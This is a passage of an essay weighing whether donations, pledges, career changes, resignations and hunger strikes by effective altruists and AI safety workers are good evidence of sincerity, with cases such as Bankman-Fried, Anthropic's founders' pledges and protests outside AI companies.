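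### Earning to give

Some effective altruists choose a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, which they call earning to give. Someone who could earn $80,000 at a charity or $400,000 at a trading firm might take the trading job and donate half the salary. Ignoring tax, they would keep $200,000, two and a half times the charity salary. The donations are still costly, because a selfish trader would keep the full $400,000. But a selfish person would also have chosen the trading job, so the choice of career is poor evidence of altruism.

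Big donors also gain influence over the organisations that depend on them, and someone who wants power might donate to get it. A stricter promise, the Further Pledge, removes some of the ambiguity. People who take it give away everything they earn above a level they set in advance, so a raise doesn't let them live any better, though it can still make them more influential.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is the hardest case for anyone who treats large donations as proof of good character. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) traces his involvement in effective altruism to a 2012 lunch with William MacAskill, who became his moral adviser. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* describes FTX as his attempt to follow MacAskill's advice to earn to give. He became one of the movement's largest donors. In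 November 2023 a jury convicted him on seven charges over the theft of $10 billion from customers and investors, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

One explanation is that Bankman-Fried donated to build a reputation that made customers and investors trust him. To the extent that he gave away other people's money, the gifts cost him little, so an insincere donor could easily have made them. The other explanation is that he sincerely wanted to do as much good as possible and thought this justified fraud. Techdirt favours something like this view, arguing that earning to give left room for the idea that the ends justify the means. Large donations fit both explanations, so they can't show which is right.

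Even if he was sincere, admirers were wrong to take his generosity as evidence of honesty. Giving money to distant strangers may show concern for them, but it doesn't show that the donor will handle customers' deposits honestly. His case is less informative about an ordinary trader who donates from a salary, because the trader's employer has already checked where the money came from and the trader gets far less attention for donating.

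### The fortunes of Anthropic's founders

The seven co-founders of Anthropic have each pledged to give away 80% of their personal stake in the company, a much bigger promise than the 10% Pledge. At Anthropic's November 2026 IPO price, this would come to $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

Anthropic's founders have so far only promised to give. In its stock market filing, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, Canelakes (2026) reported on November 23 in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The founders haven't settled the amounts, timing or recipients, and Canelakes reported no payment under the pledges. Restrictions on selling shares after the offering could bind the founders for up to a year, so sincere and insincere founders would look much the same at this stage, and the lack of reported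 payments isn't evidence of bad faith.

Pollard adds that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Such a gift would help children, but it could also please the administration. Other money connected with Anthropic doesn't count towards the founders' promise:

- The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a Public Benefit Fund. It owns the fund and has announced no timetable for distributing the money.
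- Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company will match with shares of its own.
- Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a political group that supports AI regulation, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported. This is political spending and not charity.

Giving away 80% of a billionaire's fortune may be a smaller sacrifice than giving away a tenth of a salary. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) puts Clark's wealth at $23.3 billion. If all of it is Anthropic stock and he gives away 80%, he will keep about $4.7 billion. A teacher who earns $60,000 and gives a tenth will keep $54,000 before tax, and will probably notice the difference in daily life more than Clark will.

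Economists often assume that each doubling of someone's money improves their life by the same amount. On that assumption, losing 80% of their money hurts about fifteen times as much as losing 10%, however rich they are. But the assumption is hard to believe for billionaires, since $4.7 billion can buy almost anything for a person's own use that $23.3 billion can.

A gift's value as evidence depends on how much someone faking generosity would lose by making it. A founder who wanted only to look generous could give away 10% and still receive a great deal of praise, so actually handing over 80% would be strong evidence against simple greed or vanity. It would be weaker evidence against a desire for power, because the founders could give through their own foundations. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, also notes that a founder could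 give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast. A separate trust limits that power because it can appoint most of the company's board.

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, have gone further. They were early investors in Anthropic, and Pollard reports, citing a spokesperson, that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Completed transfers on that scale are unusual. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks the urgency people feel about AI may lead those it has made rich to give sooner.

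### Where the money goes

A donation is also a smaller sacrifice if some of it comes back to the donor. Jacob Davis argues in *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, 2026) that the movement now spends much of its money on a "self-selecting" community of its own researchers and activists. Coefficient Giving, the movement's dominant grantmaker, granted roughly $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million went to reducing long-term and existential risks, mostly from AI, and about $150 million went to global health and development. Davis says the AI money supports a very large number of conferences, think tanks and fellowships. He doubts that AI safety meets the movement's own tests for a good cause, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe and the field is no longer short of money.

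AI now gets more than half of Coefficient Giving's money, or close to it, but the figures don't show how much of that goes to effective altruists. Funding people who work on a cause isn't self-serving in itself, just as cancer research funding isn't self-serving because it pays cancer researchers. It depends on whether funders choose people because they belong to the movement or because they do the best work, which a breakdown by cause can't show. Coefficient Giving has also kept funding work far outside the community. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money mainly to global health, to $1 billion.

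Davis's argument still matters for judging individual donors. A donor who pays for mosquito nets in a country they will never visit gets little in return except a reputation, while one who funds an AI safety institute may also be supporting friends, a future employer, or a social circle that admires them. Funding the institute is some evidence that the donor believes in its work, but paying for nets is better evidence that a donor wants to help strangers.

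## Whether sacrifice proves sincerity: career changes and hunger strikes

Besides money, effective altruists and AI campaigners have given up foods they like, jobs and company stock, and a few have gone on hunger strike. Holly Elmore, who later founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argued on the EA Forum that such displays of commitment deserve more respect than they get, because they are sometimes the only evidence of whether someone can be trusted.

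### Judging people when results come too late

Elmore starts with work that nobody can judge by its results. When a charity can measure its effects, it hardly matters whether the staff are virtuous. But someone with a plan to steer the long-term future will make thousands of judgment calls, and the results will be known far too late to correct them. Outsiders can assess the plan itself, but Elmore thinks most of them have little else to go on besides that person's character, and that sacrifices are evidence of character.

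Elmore's main example is veganism. It takes forethought and regular social sacrifices, so someone who keeps it up is probably conscientious and committed to the cause, though it may not be their best way to help animals. Someone who drops it for something more effective does more good, but makes it harder for others to tell whether they care. Elmore wrote partly because she had lost this clear signal herself, after making a "moral trade" (a deal in which people with different values each do something for the other's cause) that involved eating dairy. She compares people who refuse to signal to a food company that skips safety tests because they waste food, so customers can't know whether its food is safe.

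The argument is more convincing about commitment than about judgment. A person who has avoided animal products for years has shown that they follow through on their principles, but this is little evidence of how well they would make those thousands of decisions. A record of accurate forecasts would be better evidence, and some people have one. The signal can also mislead, since Sam Bankman-Fried was a vegan. Elmore replies that a signal can be useful without being perfectly reliable. That is right, but a small chance of being fooled matters a great deal when the person is handling billions of dollars.

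She also wants people to apply these signals to themselves. Someone who claims to care about animals but keeps finding reasons not to change their diet has learned something about their own motives.

### When sacrifice becomes the goal

Wei Dai replied to Elmore with the example of the Cultural Revolution. Chanting slogans with the crowd was easy to fake, and the signals that were hard to fake included stabbing a "reactionary" professor or shooting at a rival faction of Red Guards. Dai's main worry about virtue signaling is that the competition can spiral out of control.

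Elmore had written that a good signal shows character relative to what the person believes is right. A sincere Red Guard meets that standard. Commitment makes people more effective at whatever they believe in, so it is reassuring only if their beliefs are good. The Red Guards' violence may not even have been good evidence of loyalty. When people who seem disloyal risk becoming the next victims, even someone with no faith in the revolution has a strong reason to join in.

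A milder version of the problem came up on the EA Forum in 2022, when the movement had plenty of money and some members worried that it was spending too freely. One commenter argued that outsiders can reasonably ask a community that calls itself altruistic to show it through acts that a desire for money or praise can't explain equally well. In practice, that seems to require visible personal sacrifice. The commenter noticed that effective altruists mostly honour clever researchers, many of whom live comfortably, and suggested that a future conference could invite someone who had once carried out an effective hunger strike to give the keynote.

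The same commenter also gave arguments against this: a talk by a good researcher teaches the audience more, a movement known for careful thinking benefits from having careful thinkers represent it, and nobody should conclude that the size of a sacrifice is what matters. The commenter tentatively thought that thinkers should still get most of the prestige, but not all of it. Someone else pointed out that several prominent effective altruists already give away at least half their income, so the two groups overlap. Another reply said that giving seemed least popular among people focused on the long-term future, and that they were also spending the most lavishly.

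A keynote slot is a reward, so offering it for sacrifice would attract some people who want the slot. It would be safer to honour sacrifices people made when no such prize was on offer.

In studies published in 2021, the psychologists Samuel Johnson and Seo Young Park found that participants thought better of people who donated time than of people who donated money, even when the sacrifice was about the same and even though participants believed that money usually does more good. They took a gift of time as a sign of emotional investment in the cause. Describing the money in terms of time, for example as a week's salary, weakened the preference and sometimes reversed it. A movement seeking admiration could therefore send its members to volunteer in person, even though their money would often do more good, or describe the 10% Pledge as about five weeks' pay a year.

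### Working for the companies

Career choices are harder to interpret than diets because a job brings pay, friends and status along with whatever good it does. Someone who leaves a $500,000 job for a nonprofit that pays $150,000 gives up $350,000 a year, which a person indifferent to the cause would rarely do. The nonprofit job may still be more enjoyable or more admired, and the pay cut may not last, but outsiders can recognise the sacrifice without knowing anything about AI.

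A safety job at an AI company is much more ambiguous evidence of sincerity. Michael Dickens, who writes on the EA Forum and LessWrong, says he finds it hard to trust that AI safety people care about AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all talked about safety when they started and, in his view, have greatly increased the danger. Many safety researchers have worked at these companies and stand to profit from faster progress, as do some grantmakers. Many also enjoy machine learning and tend to conclude that machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. Dickens suspects some of them want superintelligence soon because it might let them live forever. He added that readers might not be able to trust him either, since his values differ from most people's.

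A DeepMind researcher replied that he knew many colleagues whose main motives included reducing the risk of extinction. He said some turned down credit for their work as long as they thought it helped, and many complained when their team drifted away from the problem. He added that if they only wanted to do interesting research, they could do it in plenty of other places. He would be shocked if even half of them did not care, though he thought scepticism about senior leaders was more reasonable. His testimony is some evidence of their sincerity because he sees how they behave without an outside audience, but he also works for the company, so outsiders will want to discount it.

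In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explains why he left Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself could play a part in that. He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help, and because he judged the world slightly safer with Anthropic in it than without, though he wasn't sure of either.

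A commenter asked Carlsmith why he would accept equity, since an employee who evaluates a model shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith answered that he could donate some of the money, but that he also cared about his own freedom and security and about helping his family. This answer is easier to believe because it makes him look less saintly. He planned to take the equity for now and keep thinking about it.

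Refusing the equity would have been a clear signal, and one Anthropic employee in the discussion had considered giving up his own for roughly that reason. But another commenter pointed out that equity can make a warning more credible. An employee who tells colleagues to delay a product, knowing that the delay will cost them all money, is arguing against self-interest. This works inside the company, where everyone knows what would hurt the share price. Outsiders often assume that talk of extinction is good for business, so they take a warning from someone with shares as advertising.

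Critics can grant all of this and still object. Someone might believe that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if Anthropic builds superintelligence first and 30% if a rival does. If a group of recruits makes Anthropic one percentage point more likely to win, they reduce the total risk by 0.15 points. If they also speed up the race enough to add 0.2 points, they have made things worse. The 0.15-point reduction also assumes that rivals stop once Anthropic has succeeded, which one LessWrong user said they wouldn't do by default. Sincere people can disagree about a calculation this close, so taking the job is weak evidence for or against their sincerity.

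Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and wants "humanists" to lead instead. A post on the EA Forum describes one way this entanglement could do harm. Effective altruists who became rich working at AI companies now donate to organisations that evaluate those companies. The usual reply, which Goedecke also gives, is that people join AI companies to reduce risk. That defends their sincerity, but a conflict of interest can bias well-meaning people, and an evaluator that depends on their donations has one whatever the donors intend.

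### Walking away

Leaving a company at a financial loss is easier to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising the company, believing that this would cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI backed down and he kept the equity. His refusal is still equally strong evidence of sincerity, because what matters is the loss he expected at the time, and he had no good reason to expect OpenAI to back down.

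Jacob Coxon gave up less, though the exact amount isn't public. His resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off the argument that Goedecke joined. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had been at the company for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. His announcement, in which he insisted that the fear inside the companies was not a marketing stunt, had more than 115 million views within about a day. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months and received shares as well. Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

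Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He warned about the whole industry, and if governments responded by slowing it down, his shares would probably lose value. This counts against the cynical view that he gains if Anthropic suffers. He also told reporters that he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so he is giving up future salaries.

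In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, concludes that Coxon was a longtime believer who went into the labs to change them and picked his moment to leave. Goertzel reports that Coxon had held a fellowship at a London "college of political technology" and received a scholarship from a foundation that funds effective altruism before working on frontier models. Coxon now hopes to do public communication like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Goertzel still grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

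If Goertzel has the history right, Coxon is more likely to be sincere, since he would have held the belief before there was a viral post to gain from it. But the same history would make his resignation weaker evidence of danger. Many readers took it as the reaction of a neutral engineer who saw something frightening at work, when he would have been worried before he started.

The Next Web reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, so the two men apparently share the belief but disagree about what to do, and their choices don't reliably show who is more afraid. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon hadn't said what anyone should do about the danger. Outsiders can't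 infer a plan from a resignation, and they have no reason to expect the person who gave up the most to have the best one.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, returned the same month. He joined the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, along with its Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation says he will keep his job as a government adviser and recuse himself there from anything to do with OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano estimates the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He doesn't think the industry is on track to make that risk acceptable, and joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly.

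Christiano holds no OpenAI equity, and the announcement doesn't mention pay, so his finances are weak evidence of his sincerity either way. He has, however, given up some of his freedom to speak. Readers noted that he now writes more softly than he would if he weren't a director. One critic took the appointment as a commitment not to discuss AI companies honestly, and resigned in protest from Constellation, a workspace for AI safety researchers where Christiano's views are influential. Others asked whether he would go public if the board ignored him. When asked, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, of the type Kokotajlo later refused, and had never said so publicly. One commenter first counted this against him but then found his explanation reasonable. For a board member, willingness to speak out is more useful to examine than financial sacrifice, because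 his value on the board depends on what he does when the company wants him to keep quiet.

Some sacrifices get little public attention. A machine learning expert on LessWrong recalled deciding about ten years earlier not to work on making AI more capable, and guessed that hundreds of others might have avoided AI companies for similar reasons. They may have passed up more money than Coxon did. News stories rarely cover jobs that people didn't take, so the famous cases are a poor sample of the sacrifices people have made.

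### The hunger strikes

At the start of September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter stopped eating and sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their work immediately, repair the harm they had done, and do everything they could to end the race to build more powerful AI. His strike lasted about a month. Michaël Trazzi began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days after Reichstadter started, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped after a week for health reasons, and Sheremet stopped after about two weeks.

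Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter did. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other major developers agreed to stop as well. Such a statement would have required little of DeepMind, because it would bind the company only if its rivals agreed. For the same reason, it would have given little evidence of the company's sincerity, though rivals may need to hear one another say it before any of them will negotiate.

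Neither company gave the strikers what they asked for. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. That is close to what Trazzi had wanted, but it came four months after the strike, and there is no good evidence that the strike influenced his answer.

People on LessWrong argued about the choice of Anthropic as the target, since many of them consider it the most careful of the leading companies. One commenter agreed that protesting against the most reckless company would seem to make more sense, but gave three reasons for choosing Anthropic. Many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a hunger striker outside would start arguments among them. Amodei had often spoken publicly about the dangers of AI and would look inconsistent if he treated the protester badly. Reichstadter's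 group had also already got into trouble at OpenAI, where members had chained themselves to the building. On this reasoning, a hunger strike works best against people who already partly agree with it. The drawback is that companies may learn that expressing concern attracts protesters.

A month without food is very strong evidence of sincerity. The strikers gained some publicity, but few people would go that long without food for a cause they didn't believe in. The strike is no evidence about whether Anthropic should shut down, because people have starved themselves for bad causes as well as good ones.

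### Whether anyone follows

Sacrifice might still persuade people. The best evidence is a 2018 study by Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues of a programme in 58 American towns, with a total of 1.4 million residents, in which local volunteers encouraged their neighbours to install solar panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme themselves recruited 62.8% more households than those who hadn't. The field data alone can't rule out that keener volunteers were both more likely to buy panels and better at selling them. So the researchers also ran three randomised survey experiments with 1,805 participants, and again found that people were more receptive to an organiser who had installed panels. The effect came from what participants thought the organiser believed, as Henrich's theory of credibility-enhancing displays predicts.

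The volunteers with panels had done what they were asking others to do, and they expected to benefit from it, not suffer for it. This supports Coxon more than it supports the hunger strikers. An engineer who quits and tells other engineers to quit is in much the same position as those volunteers. Reichstadter wasn't asking anyone else to stop eating, so his strike showed how strongly he felt but not what following his advice would be like.
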